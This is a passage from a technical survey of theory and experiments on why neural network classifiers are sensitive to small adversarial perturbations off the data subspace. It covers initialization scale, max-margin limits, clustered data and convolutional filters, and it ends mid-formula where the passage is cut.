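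Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. They measured the average size of the inner product between the input gradient and a random vector from a small ball. Because all directions are equally likely for this vector, the average is proportional to the average length of the gradient, so it captures changes in worst-case sensitivity to first order.

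Zhu and colleagues compared two initializations for two-layer networks on MNIST. One was the common He initialization, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. The other gave the weights in both layers a standard deviation of 1/m², which is one millionth for m = 1,000 neurons. The networks with the smaller initialization had much smaller gradients after training. However, Zhu and colleagues do not divide the gradient by the output, so a network with small outputs scores well on their measure even if its labels flip easily. Their theorem for the smaller initialization also covers only the early part of training.

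For deep networks in the lazy regime, they found that the effect of the initialization scale compounds across layers. Halving the He variance in every layer, which gives LeCun initialization, multiplies their bound on the sensitivity by about 0.71 for each extra layer. It also weakens the signal at every layer, which they note makes deep networks difficult to train.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, proved an upper bound for networks of any depth. A perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most

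ε · Π (2^t ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W*‖), multiplied over the layers,

where W₀ is a layer's starting weight matrix, W* is the matrix that training approaches, and t is the number of epochs. The bound grows with the starting weights, but it is extremely loose. After 10 epochs, each layer already contributes a factor of 1,024. A small step size makes the growth with t slower.

If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least at some rate μ in every direction, their bound on each layer becomes

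(1 − μ/L)^t ‖W₀‖ + 2‖W*‖,

where L limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The starting weights then stop mattering after enough training. Data in a subspace violate this assumption in the simplest possible way, because the loss is completely flat in the frozen weights and their starting values last forever. Weight decay supplies the missing curvature in those directions. Setting μ = λ and the step size η = 1/L turns the factor (1 − μ/L)^t into the (1 − ηλ)^t of Theorem 6.2.

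Most of their experiments used graph neural networks, which classify items in a network of links, such as papers that cite each other. Raising the variance of the starting weights made attacks succeed more often. When the number of links the attacker could alter was 30% or 40% of the graph's total, the success rate differed by 5 to 15 percentage points depending on the variance. On MNIST, they compared four ways of drawing the starting weights in an ordinary network. All four had similar accuracy on clean images, but under an attack with ε = 0.1, the best and worst differed by about 60 percentage points. The methods differ in the shape of the distribution as well as its scale, so scale alone may not explain this gap.

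In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), stronger weight decay also gave networks a smaller Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output can change in any direction. It also raised certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted label provably cannot change within a given distance. Both measures cover every direction, so these results suggest that weight decay can help within the data subspace too, which Theorem 6.2 does not address.

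### What small starting weights cost

Setting β to zero would remove the frozen part, but all neurons with the same output weight would then start identical and receive identical updates. The network could never do more than a network of two neurons, one for each sign of the output weight. Ennadir and colleagues likewise warn that zero or constant starting weights usually lead to poor learning. If P is known, one can instead remove only the off-subspace part of the starting weights, or project every input onto P before classifying it. Several experimental defences similarly project inputs onto an estimated data manifold.

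A small but nonzero initialization need not slow training much if the output layer keeps its standard size, as it does in the theorems, because the update to w_i contains u_i and x but not the length of w_i. In the running example, the first step of size 0.001 on an example moves its output toward the correct label by about 0.2, whether β is 1/28 or forty times smaller.

Training takes longer when both layers are trained from small initial weights, because each layer's updates are proportional to the other layer's weights. If two weights start at ε and each grows at a rate proportional to the other, they grow exponentially and take time proportional to log(1/ε) to reach ordinary size. Starting them forty times smaller adds log 40 ≈ 3.7 units of time, where one unit is the time they take to grow by a factor of e.

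*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) has a result of this form for ReLU networks. With n examples, h neurons and starting scale ε, the loss begins to fall substantially after a time of order

(1/n) · log(1/(√h · ε)).

Before that, the neurons mainly change direction. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) likewise finds that the weights in a network without ReLUs first turn towards the relevant directions while the loss barely changes. The weights become noticeably large only at a time of about log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the initial weights.

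A smaller initialization can also slow the later part of training. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses a simpler model, in which each input coordinate has its own weights. The loss in this model eventually falls exponentially, but at a lower rate when the initialization is smaller. However, the trained model then generalises better when only a few coordinates matter.

Training from small initial weights can produce a larger final weight norm than training from large ones. This happened in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) for a ReLU network with 100 neurons and five inputs, trained with slight weight decay (λ = 10⁻⁵), even though the weights that started small concentrated on a few directions within 1,000 epochs. The frozen weights contribute nothing to this growth, so a smaller initialization can reduce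 off-subspace sensitivity while increasing the overall weight norm, on which bounds like Ennadir and colleagues' depend.

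## 2024: whether the sensitivity survives training to convergence

The 2023 theorems describe a network after a finite number of training steps. Haldar and colleagues objected in 2024 that the frozen weights no longer matter in the limit of infinite training. They therefore attributed the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues had found to finite training and large starting weights. They accepted that this remains a factor in practice, where training is always finite, but denied that it is the main cause of off-manifold adversarial examples. Instead, they proposed a model of clustered data in which the sensitivity persists at convergence.

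### The max-margin limit

The objection rests on a theorem about what gradient training converges to. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all the trained weights are multiplied by c. For a ReLU network without biases, L is the number of trained layers, so L = 1 in the 2023 setting and L = 2 if the output layer is trained too.

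Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can settle down. To compare directions, Lyu and Li divide the margin by ‖θ‖^L, where θ stands for all the trained weights. They proved that a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases after the loss has become small enough. They also proved that any direction the weights approach is a KKT point of the problem

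minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_j·N(x_j) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum under these constraints, but it need not be even a local minimum. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The direction in question is the max-margin limit.

For the first layer, the KKT conditions give

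w_i = u_i Σ λ_j y_j a_ij x_j, summed over the training examples.

Each multiplier λ_j is non-negative, and is zero unless example j lies exactly on the margin. The factor a_ij is 1 if neuron i is active on example j, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 if its input is exactly zero. So every weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in P, the weight vectors do too, and a perturbation z of any length orthogonal to P leaves the output unchanged.

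By the freezing lemma, the orthogonal weights keep their initial values throughout training while the rest of the weight vector grows. Haldar and colleagues describe this as the orthogonal weights converging to 0, which is true of their share of the total weight vector but not of the weights themselves.

The objection is correct about the limit. For the 2023 network, the guarantee derived earlier from the spectral norm of the frozen weights proves it directly. No off-subspace step shorter than |N(x)|/‖Ŵ‖ can flip the label, and because ‖Ŵ‖ never changes while the outputs at the training points grow without bound, the step needed to flip a training point's label also grows without bound.

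### How slowly the sensitivity fades

Lyu and Li proved, however, that the norm of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/L) with training time t, so the output grows only like log t. If only the first layer trains and the set of active neurons stops changing, the off-subspace gradient stays constant and the estimated flip distance also grows like log t. If both layers train, the output weights grow like √(log t) and amplify the frozen weights, so the estimated flip distance grows only like √(log t).

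The following figures are an estimate for the running example, using the two training inputs from the discussion of weight decay: x and −x, both of length 28, with opposite labels. Half the neurons are active at x, so a step of size 0.02 raises the output q by about

0.02 · 784 · ½ / (1 + e^q) = 7.84 / (1 + e^q).

Reaching an output of q therefore takes about e^q/7.84 steps. Dividing q by the typical gradient of 0.69 gives the estimated flip distance:

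| Training steps | Output at x | Estimated flip distance | Share of input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 13 | 46% |
| 1 million | 15.9 | 23 | 82% |
| 34 million | 19.4 | 28 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 22.8 | 33 | 117% |

The flip distance takes tens of millions of steps to reach the length of the input, and a perturbation that long is no longer small. But the table is also evidence against the 2023 effect, because on data this easy, a thousand steps already push the flip distance to nearly half the input's length. Real classes lie closer together, which lowers the normalized margin that the network can achieve. If that margin is ten times smaller, the same output takes about a hundred times as many steps.

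Arithmetic precision also limits training. With 100 neurons, each step changes a weight by about 0.002/(1 + e^q). Computers usually store weights in single precision, where neighbouring numbers near 0.1 are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart. Once the output q passes roughly 13, most of the changes are too small to alter the stored weights, and training stalls.

The weights are far from the max-margin direction at this stage. After 34 million steps with 100 neurons, the frozen part still makes up about 94% of each weight vector's squared length, and the part in the data subspace would match it in length only after roughly 10⁵⁸ steps. The off-subspace sensitivity fades because the output grows, long before the weights approach the max-margin direction.

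Experimenters who want to observe the limit have to speed up training. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size of 0.01, and after 10,000 epochs its normalized margin was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. When they instead increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of epochs, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Whether the 2023 effect counts as an artefact therefore depends on which network one wants to explain. In a network trained for an ordinary length of time, the frozen weights are still at full size. However, the objection does show that they cannot explain fragility that persists however long one trains.

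### Networks that are fragile at the limit

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir had proved that such fragility exists before Haldar and colleagues wrote. Their 2022 paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that the max-margin limit can itself be vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, even when a robust network fits the same data.

Their simplest example has d training inputs, each of length √d and each pointing along its own coordinate axis. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Consider two networks with one neuron per training input, where the output weight is that input's label:

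- In the robust network, neuron j has weights 2x_j/d and bias −1.
- In the fragile network, neuron j has weights x_j/d and no bias.

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training input. The fragile network has smaller weights and biases, so it is a better solution to the max-margin problem. But in that network, each training input lies exactly on the activation threshold of all the other neurons, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can activate them.

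At d = 784, we can flip the predicted label of an input labeled +1 by adding 4/d times the sum of all 392 inputs labeled −1. This perturbation has length 2√2 ≈ 2.8. It raises the input to each opposing neuron by only 4/784, but together these neurons subtract 2 from the output, changing it from 1 to −1. In the robust network, a perturbation shorter than √d/2 = 14 affects only one neuron and can't flip the label.

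The general theorem covers r training inputs of length √d whose inner products are at most p in size, provided that

r ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

If each class makes up at least a fraction c of the data, then at every KKT point some multiple of Σ y_j x_j flips the sign of the output on every training input when it is subtracted from inputs in the positive class and added to those in the negative class. The length of this perturbation is at most of order √(d/r)/c. When r is proportional to d and the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this bound is a constant, while the inputs have length √d.

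The proof is structured much like that of Theorem 5.1, with the training inputs in place of the frozen weights. At a KKT point, w_i is u_i times a combination of the vectors y_j x_j with non-negative coefficients. The inner product of w_i with Σ y_j x_j therefore consists of terms with the sign of u_i plus cross terms between different inputs. The cross terms are small because the inputs are nearly orthogonal.

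The condition on r excludes ordinary data sets, since it allows only about √d/log d random points on a sphere. Vardi and colleagues relaxed it so that only the points on the margin have to satisfy it, and ran experiments to test whether the condition matters. They used up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions. To get close to the limit, they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, multiplying the step size by 1.1 every 100 iterations. The predicted perturbation flipped the classification of all the points on the margin at a length well below √d, and this length was almost the same for networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons.

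Unlike the frozen weights, this mechanism doesn't involve the initialization, and it acts inside the span of the training data, since the perturbation is a sum of training inputs. It also offers an explanation of why perturbations transfer between networks, which the frozen weights cannot. The perturbation depends only on the training set, so the same one works on every network that converges on those data.

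Lyu and Li, however, had suggested that training longer could improve robustness, because the normalized margin of a fully connected ReLU network is a lower bound on the flip distance of its training points. They measured noticeable improvements on both training and test images. The two results are compatible because the bound can be very loose. In the fragile network above, after rescaling each neuron so that its weights in the two layers have equal norms, the normalized margin is 1/56 ≈ 0.018, while the perturbation that flips the network's labels has length 2.8.

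### Clusters, and a change of activation function

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same month as the 2023 subspace paper and extended Vardi and colleagues' result from training points to test points. The data form K clusters, each with a single label and a centre of length √d. The examples in a cluster scatter around its centre with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The network has biases, and both layers are trained.

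If the centres are nearly orthogonal and the number of training examples is at least of order K, up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability every KKT point classifies new examples well but is non-robust. A perturbation much shorter than √d flips its output on a test example, although there is a two-layer network for which this requires a perturbation of order √d. As before, the same perturbation works for many inputs and many networks. The result does not depend on the number of neurons.

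Frei and colleagues chose clusters because the distance between them is large, so the data don't force the network to be fragile. Their near-orthogonality condition is

K · (p + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10,

where p is now the largest inner product between two centres. In 784 dimensions it allows at most two clusters, even if the centres are exactly orthogonal and σ is only 1/28. With σ = 1, two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. This is another asymptotic theorem, like the 2023 flip theorem with its width condition.

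The result also depends on the ReLU. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version that raises each neuron's positive input to a power, and they reached a contrary conclusion for clustered data.

The fragile network above shows why raising each ReLU's output to a power could help. Suppose we square it. The training outputs are still 1 and −1, but under the perturbation of length 2.8, each of the 392 opposing neurons now contributes only (4/784)², so the output falls from 1 to about 0.99. Flipping the label along the same direction now takes a perturbation of length √d = 28. Without squaring, slight responses from many neurons can add up to flip the label, but squaring makes them negligible. This calculation takes the weights as given, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

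### Clusters with their own offsets

Haldar and colleagues took the clusters of Frei and colleagues and placed them in a larger space. Suppose the signal has s dimensions, the input has D, and g = D − s is the gap between them. An example from cluster r is

x̃ = Mx + ζ_r + ω.

Here x is the s-dimensional signal, which lies close to a cluster centre of length √s, and M is a D × s matrix that embeds x without changing any distances. Each cluster has its own random shift ζ_r, which all its examples share and which has variance τ² in each of the D coordinates. The last term, ω, is noise of length at most 1.

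Each cluster is now shifted away from the signal space by its own orthogonal offset. Within a cluster, the examples vary only in directions parallel to the signal space, apart from the noise. But this offset identifies the cluster, so training adjusts the weight components orthogonal to the signal space. Haldar and colleagues call these components "volatile biases" because they act on each cluster like an extra bias term during training.

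Their "off-manifold" directions are orthogonal to the signal space, the image of M, but not all of them are orthogonal to the training data. Without the noise, the training inputs span up to s + K dimensions, and the K extra dimensions come from the shifts. In the terms used for the 2023 theorems, the shifts belong to the data subspace P, so the freezing lemma applies only to directions orthogonal to both the signal space and the shifts.

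Theorem 4.1 of their paper states that at the max-margin limit, the network correctly classifies any new example of this kind, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−D/16). Theorem 4.2 gives perturbations that flip the prediction, one off the signal space and one within it. With c the share of clusters in the smaller class, their sizes are at most of the following order:

| | Length (L2) | Largest change to one coordinate (L∞) |
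|---|---|---|
| Off the signal space | s / (c√(Kgτ²)) | s√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) |
| Within the signal space | √(s / (c²K(2 + τ²))) | (√s + τ√(2 log 2s)) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

The off-manifold perturbation is a multiple of Σ y_r Πζ_r, where Π now projects onto the directions orthogonal to the signal space. Subtracting it from an example labelled +1 moves the example away from its own class's shifts and towards those of the other class. The objection to off-subspace perturbations, that they only move an input further from every possible example, therefore doesn't apply here. A network that uses these shifts is using real information about the class. The shifts resemble the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues more than they resemble random weights left over from initialization.

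### The bounds compared with the input's length

Haldar and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that a larger dimension gap makes the network more vulnerable. This summary needs qualification for L2 length. The shifts have length about τ√D, and the assumptions limit this to the order of √s, the length of the cluster centres, so τ cannot stay fixed while D grows.

If the shifts are that long, the L2 bound off the signal space is √(s/K)/c, up to constants, or 1/(c√K) relative to an input length of √s. This ratio falls as the number of clusters rises, but it doesn't depend on the dimension gap. The bound within the signal space is of the same order, so the theorem doesn't show that the network is more vulnerable in L2 along off-manifold directions. If the shifts instead have length about 1, the bound is s/(c√K). Because the assumptions require K to be less than s/10, this bound is more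 than six times the length of a cluster centre, before counting the hidden constants.

Only the L∞ size tends to zero as the gap grows, because a vector of fixed length spread over more coordinates has smaller entries. The bound within the signal space does not shrink in this way because it allows for a matrix M that concentrates the signal in a few coordinates. In the paper's simulations, where M was random, the L∞ size of the on-manifold attack also approached zero, which the paper attributes to the choice of M.

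For two clusters, the theorem also assumes shifts longer than about 53, because otherwise the noise could overwhelm them. Keeping such clusters nearly orthogonal then requires roughly 50 million signal dimensions or more. The experiments use 100 signal dimensions, so they test whether the trends hold far outside the range the theorem covers.

### Simulations with small starting weights

For the simulations, Haldar and colleagues generated 1,000 examples whose cluster centres had length about 10, with shifts of length about 1 or about 10. They trained a two-layer network with 2,000 neurons for 1,000 full gradient steps of size 0.1, and repeated each run ten times. They then attacked the network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and recorded the perturbation size at which accuracy fell to 10%. They ran the attack in three ways, with perturbations unrestricted, confined to the signal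 space, or confined to directions orthogonal to it.

With 100 signal dimensions and a growing input dimension D, the L2 attack strengths followed the trends expected from the theorem. The share of the unrestricted attack's perturbation that lay in the signal space fell as D rose. In a second simulation with D fixed at 2,000, raising the number of signal dimensions made the network more robust.

A thousand training steps is far from the max-margin limit, so these networks still had their frozen weights. An attack orthogonal to the signal space can use both the frozen weights and the trained weights along the shifts, and the trends alone don't show which of the two caused them.

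The runs with other initializations come closer to separating them. Haldar and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by 0.01 in one run and used weight decay of 0.1 for 500 steps in another. If the step size remained 0.1, the decay multiplied the frozen weights by 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. Either change removes about 99% of the frozen part. If the data lay in a subspace and the output layer stayed fixed, then by Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 this should nearly eliminate the sensitivity. But the networks became only slightly more robust, and they remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks.

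This is the paper's best evidence for its main claim. When clusters differ slightly in many directions, training itself makes the network sensitive along those directions, and neither remedy from 2023 removes that sensitivity. This doesn't contradict the 2023 theorems, because they assume the data lies in a subspace, and all the simulated data had shifts that break this assumption. A run with the shifts set to zero would have shown whether the remedies work in the same network when the assumption holds.

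### Padded digits and enlarged photographs

Haldar and colleagues could not remove dimensions from MNIST without losing information, so they added dimensions by putting a border of grey pixels, with value 0.5, around each digit. A border three pixels wide enlarges the image from 28 × 28 to 34 × 34, or from 784 dimensions to 1,156, and leaves the distances between images unchanged. They trained a small convolutional network with Adam, either for 10 epochs or until the loss reached 0.02, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

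Wider borders made the network easier to fool. The L2 perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to a given low level shrank at first and then levelled off, and accuracy under L∞ attacks fell. Accuracy under L∞ attacks also fell with wider borders on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

The experiment fits the 2023 mechanism at least as well as it fits Haldar and colleagues' own model. The grey border is identical for every digit, so it contains no shift that distinguishes one cluster from another. It acts as an offset that adds a single direction to the span of the data, and all the other new directions are orthogonal to every training image. In a fully connected network trained by gradient descent, the weights in those directions would keep their starting values. This argument doesn't carry over directly to a convolutional network, which applies the same first-layer weights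 to the border and the digit, or to Adam, which doesn't in general keep such weights fixed. Repeating the experiment with smaller starting weights could help distinguish the explanations, but Haldar and colleagues report that comparison only for the simulated data.

The last experiment used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, scaled to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of input dimensions rises from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimates of intrinsic dimension barely change. One method gives 12 at every size, and another gives estimates from 28.9 to 31.3. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, reached about 99% accuracy after 20 epochs of training at each size. Under L∞ attacks of up to 16/255 per pixel, the networks trained on larger images lost more accuracy.

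This change is less artificial than adding a grey border, and the result agrees with the L∞ part of Theorem 4.2. It differs from what Tanay and Griffin found for linear classifiers on enlarged digits, where the perturbation needed grew in proportion to the image. But a larger photograph contains fine detail that the smaller one lacks, and each filter in the same network covers a smaller part of the scene. The experiment can't separate these effects from that of the dimension gap, or sensitivity produced by training from sensitivity left over from the initial weights.

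Haldar and colleagues also use the dimension gap to explain why adversarial training works. This defence trains the network on perturbed images, which fill a small ball around each original in all D dimensions, so every direction has training data. The freezing lemma gives a similar reason to expect it to work, since the lemma no longer applies once the inputs leave the data subspace. Haldar and colleagues offer their explanation as motivation and did not test it. They add that representing data with so many dimensions takes many more examples, which may be why adversarial training is so demanding.

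## 2023 to 2026: curved data, convolutions and deeper networks

The clusters of Haldar and colleagues are flat and parallel apart from noise, whereas real images more plausibly vary along curved surfaces. Melamed and colleagues left the curved case as Open Problem 7.1 of their 2023 paper. It concerns a network trained on examples drawn from a manifold M in R^d, and a point x₀ on M. The tangent space at x₀ is the flat sheet that touches M there, so it contains the directions in which nearby data vary. The problem is to find conditions on M, the distribution and the network under which some small perturbation of x₀, orthogonal to the tangent space, flips the label.

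The 2023 theorems cover the special case where every point has the same tangent space. The problem appears to be still open for curved manifolds.

### Why the proof fails on a circle

Suppose the training inputs lie on a circle of radius 28 in the plane, centred at the origin. Near x₀, the data barely vary in the radial direction at x₀, which is orthogonal to the tangent. Moving 2.8 along the circle from x₀ changes the position in that direction by only 0.14. But any two training points that are not on the same line through the origin span the whole plane, so ℓ = 0. Gradient steps add multiples of both points to the weight vectors, so no part of any weight vector is frozen.

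The conclusion also fails on this circle. A two-layer ReLU network without biases satisfies N(cx) = c·N(x) for every c > 0, so moving x₀ radially only rescales the output, and the sign cannot change before x₀ reaches the centre, a distance of 28. Any answer to the open problem must exclude such cases. With biases, the output no longer scales this way, so a short radial step might flip the label, but no theorem guarantees it.

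If the same circle lies in a 784-dimensional space, it spans a two-dimensional plane, and the other 782 dimensions are orthogonal to every tangent. The 2023 theorems then apply with that plane as P. The same reasoning covers any manifold whose linear span is smaller than the full space, so the open question concerns directions orthogonal to the tangent space but inside the span. The 2023 experiment on a 28-dimensional sphere does not answer it, because its attacks inside the span did not separate radial from tangential directions.

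Principal component analysis has the same limitation, because it assigns two dimensions to a circle and so counts the radial direction as one in which the data vary. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which applies the 2023 analysis to networks that classify text, notes that ℓ cannot be calculated exactly for real data and that, on a curved manifold, simple linear methods may count off-manifold directions as on-manifold ones.

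A small training set gets around the difficulty. However the manifold curves, r examples span at most r dimensions. If the manifold has s dimensions, then at a training point at least d − r − s dimensions are orthogonal both to all the training data and to the tangent space. The weights in those dimensions are frozen, and the proof of Theorem 4.1 gives an input gradient of at least

√(k(d − r − s) / (2md))

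in them. For 300 examples from a 10-dimensional manifold in 784 dimensions, with half the neurons active, this is about 0.39. The argument gives nothing for a training set as large as MNIST's, apart from the pixels that are always black. It also fails at test points outside the span of the training set. And a perturbation in these directions may lead towards parts of the manifold that the training set missed, where a new label could be right.

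### What a proof for curved data would need

Let n be a unit vector orthogonal to the tangent space at x₀. After training, the weight of neuron i along n is

⟨w_i, n⟩ = starting value − η Σ c_ij ⟨x_j, n⟩, summed over all examples and steps.

In the 2023 setting, every ⟨x_j, n⟩ is zero. On a curved manifold, a proof would have to either bound the sum or show that it adds to the sensitivity instead of cancelling it. The proof would also need to replace the independence step, which fails once the training inputs have components along n.

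How much the sum matters depends on the task. In the earlier example with opposite training inputs x and −x, if x has a component of length 1 outside P, training to an output of 6.7 adds about 6.7/784 ≈ 0.009 to the off-subspace gradient, compared with 0.69 from the starting weights. The 2023 effect should persist in this case, although its proof no longer applies. But if two inputs of opposite classes differ only by a step of 0.2 along n, outputs of 0.3 and −0.3 require an average slope of 3 between them, more than four times the contribution of the starting weights. That sensitivity comes from training, as in the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin, and n carries information about the class.

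A proof could also rely on the max-margin limit instead of the starting weights. Vardi and colleagues did this for nearly orthogonal data, and Haldar and colleagues did it for clusters. Neither result covers a densely sampled smooth curved manifold, where neighbouring examples are far from orthogonal.

### Deeper networks

In a deep fully connected network the first layer still freezes, and more of the 2023 argument survives than one might expect. Let a_i be the rate at which the output changes with the input to first-layer neuron i. The off-subspace gradient at a point of P is then

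Σ a_i ŵ_i, summed over the first layer,

where ŵ_i is again the frozen part of w_i. In a two-layer network a_i is just the output weight of an active neuron. In a deeper one it depends on all the later layers, which training changes. As with a trained output layer, though, the numbers a_i are independent of the frozen weights, because the later layers receive the training inputs only through the first. The chi-squared calculation therefore gives a length of at least

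‖a‖ · √(ℓ / (2d)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

A lower bound on ‖a‖ is still missing. In the 2023 network, ‖a‖ equals √(k/m), but in a deep network, training could in principle make it small. If there are no biases, the output is the inner product of a with the vector of first-layer activations, so ‖a‖ is at least |N(x₀)| divided by the length of that vector. This stops the gradient from vanishing where the output is large. The bound is weak for wide networks, because the length of the activation vector grows with the square root of the width.

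The proof that labels flip is harder to extend to deeper networks because it relies on each neuron having an output weight of fixed sign. With more layers, the same neuron can raise the output at one input and lower it at another. The split into supporting and opposing neurons therefore changes from point to point, and the vector V that worked for every input has no obvious counterpart. The five-layer demonstration from 2023 suggests that the effect persists, and the bounds of He, Tsai and Ward put an upper limit on its size, but neither proves that a short perturbation exists.

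Such a proof would be easier if the gradient changed little between an image and its adversarial example. In 2024, Melamed and colleagues measured this change on two large image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed along random directions. Along the gradient direction, it changed only slightly over each hundredth of the way, but the changes accumulated. The average relative change was nearly the same for both classifiers, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many dimensions. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity. However, their formal definition requires the relative change to tend to zero as the dimension grows, and two classifiers with different architectures and perturbation limits cannot show whether it does.

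### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies one small weight vector, called a filter, to every patch of the image. The gradient for a filter is a linear combination of patches, so training leaves unchanged only the part of the filter that is orthogonal to all the patches in the training set. The span of these patches determines that part, whether or not the images span the input space.

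A three-pixel example shows the difference. Suppose every training image is a multiple of (0, 1, 0) and the filter covers two neighbouring pixels. The images span one dimension out of three, but their patches are multiples of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which span the whole filter space, so no part of the filter stays frozen at its initial value. If an attacker brightens the first pixel, a direction orthogonal to all the data, the filter multiplies that change by a weight that training has adjusted.

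Real images behave like this example when the filters are small. A 3 × 3 filter on grey images has nine weights, and a single digit usually contains enough different patches to span all nine dimensions. Projecting MNIST onto 32 principal components leaves 752 empty dimensions in the input space but almost certainly none in the filter space. If a network with 3 × 3 filters is fragile in those 752 directions, leftover first-layer weights are not the reason. Larger filters are more likely to leave empty dimensions in the filter space, since they have more weights and patches of natural images vary little in their finest detail.

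Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network with fixed output weights, much like the 2023 network. Each image in their model consists of a few patches, some taken from a set of 2K orthonormal vectors that indicate the class and the rest Gaussian noise orthogonal to that set. They measured the stable rank of the filters, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. With small starting weights and enough training, it ends close to 2K, even when noise makes the stable rank of the data far higher. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with noise patches around simplified images, the rank of the filters also stayed near that of the clean images.

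The trained filters contain more than the signal, because training leaves most of each filter's initial value unchanged. The theorem requires the filter dimension to be at least of order n⁴ for n training images, up to logarithmic factors, so the training patches are far too few to span the filter space. The unchanged part barely raises the stable rank because the trained part outgrows it. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 783 singular values of 0.01 has a stable rank of only 1.08. Zhang and colleagues did not study adversarial perturbations, and their theorem does not establish how sensitive the network is to perturbations in the directions that training leaves unchanged.

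### Other losses, widths and norms

Few theorems build directly on those of 2023. The 2024 result for smooth activation functions extends them the most. It holds for a general loss, not only logistic loss, but still assumes that the data lie exactly in a subspace.

Melamed and colleagues asked in 2023 for results in other norms. To first order, these follow from the same Gaussian calculation. Suppose the 752 off-subspace directions of the running example are individual pixels that are always black. Each entry of the off-subspace gradient is then an independent Gaussian with standard deviation √(1/(2 · 784)) ≈ 0.025. The absolute values of these entries sum to about 15, so an attacker who may change every pixel by at most ε can change the output by about 15ε. Changing the output by 0.3 therefore requires ε ≈ 0.02. If the limit is instead on the total change over all pixels (the L1 norm), the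 best attack changes only the pixel with the largest entry, about 0.08, and must change it by about 3.6, several times a typical pixel value. The same frozen weights therefore leave the network much more exposed to faint changes across all pixels than to a change in a single pixel. Both estimates assume that the gradient stays constant as the input changes.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites the 2023 paper as a case where the max-margin limit is non-robust. This is a misreading, because the 2023 paper's theorems concern finite training. The 2026 paper's theorem concerns a network of two neurons with biases, trained with the exponential loss on two inputs on a line, −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent converges to it, but from almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only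 like 1/ln t after t steps.

They call this prohibitively slow, though the error can be small long before it vanishes. The boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂),

where the numerator tends to a constant set by the starting weights and the denominator grows like ln t. With a constant of 0.25 and a denominator of 12, the boundary is about 0.02 from the best position, and the flip distance is already 98% of the optimum. The two inputs span the line, so there are no off-subspace directions in this model. It does add a proved rate, for a non-linear network, to the evidence that max-margin limits describe ordinary training poorly.

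### Where the perturbations of real classifiers lie

The manifold of photographs is unknown, so experimenters have to approximate it or measure something else. Shamir and colleagues approximated it with autoencoders. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a similar study that approximated the manifold of each class with an image-generating network. The adversarial examples in that study lay off the manifold of their class, though other adversarial examples existed on it. The reliability of both kinds of study depends on how accurate the approximation is.

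Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested whether adversarial perturbations lie in a subspace computed from the network. Their method subtracts each layer's values before the ReLU from those after it and maps the difference back to the input through the transposed weights. This gives one direction per ReLU layer, which differs from image to image. They attacked a convolutional MNIST classifier with perturbations up to a tenth of the image's length and succeeded on 28.01% of the test digits. The success rate fell to 9.20% when they removed the part of each perturbation in these directions, and to 25.42% when they instead removed the part in a random subspace of the same dimension.

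So a handful of directions accounts for much of the effect, but they need not be the ones in the 2023 theorems. Applied to the two-layer network, the formula gives the single direction

Σ |⟨w_i, x⟩| w_i, summed over the inactive neurons,

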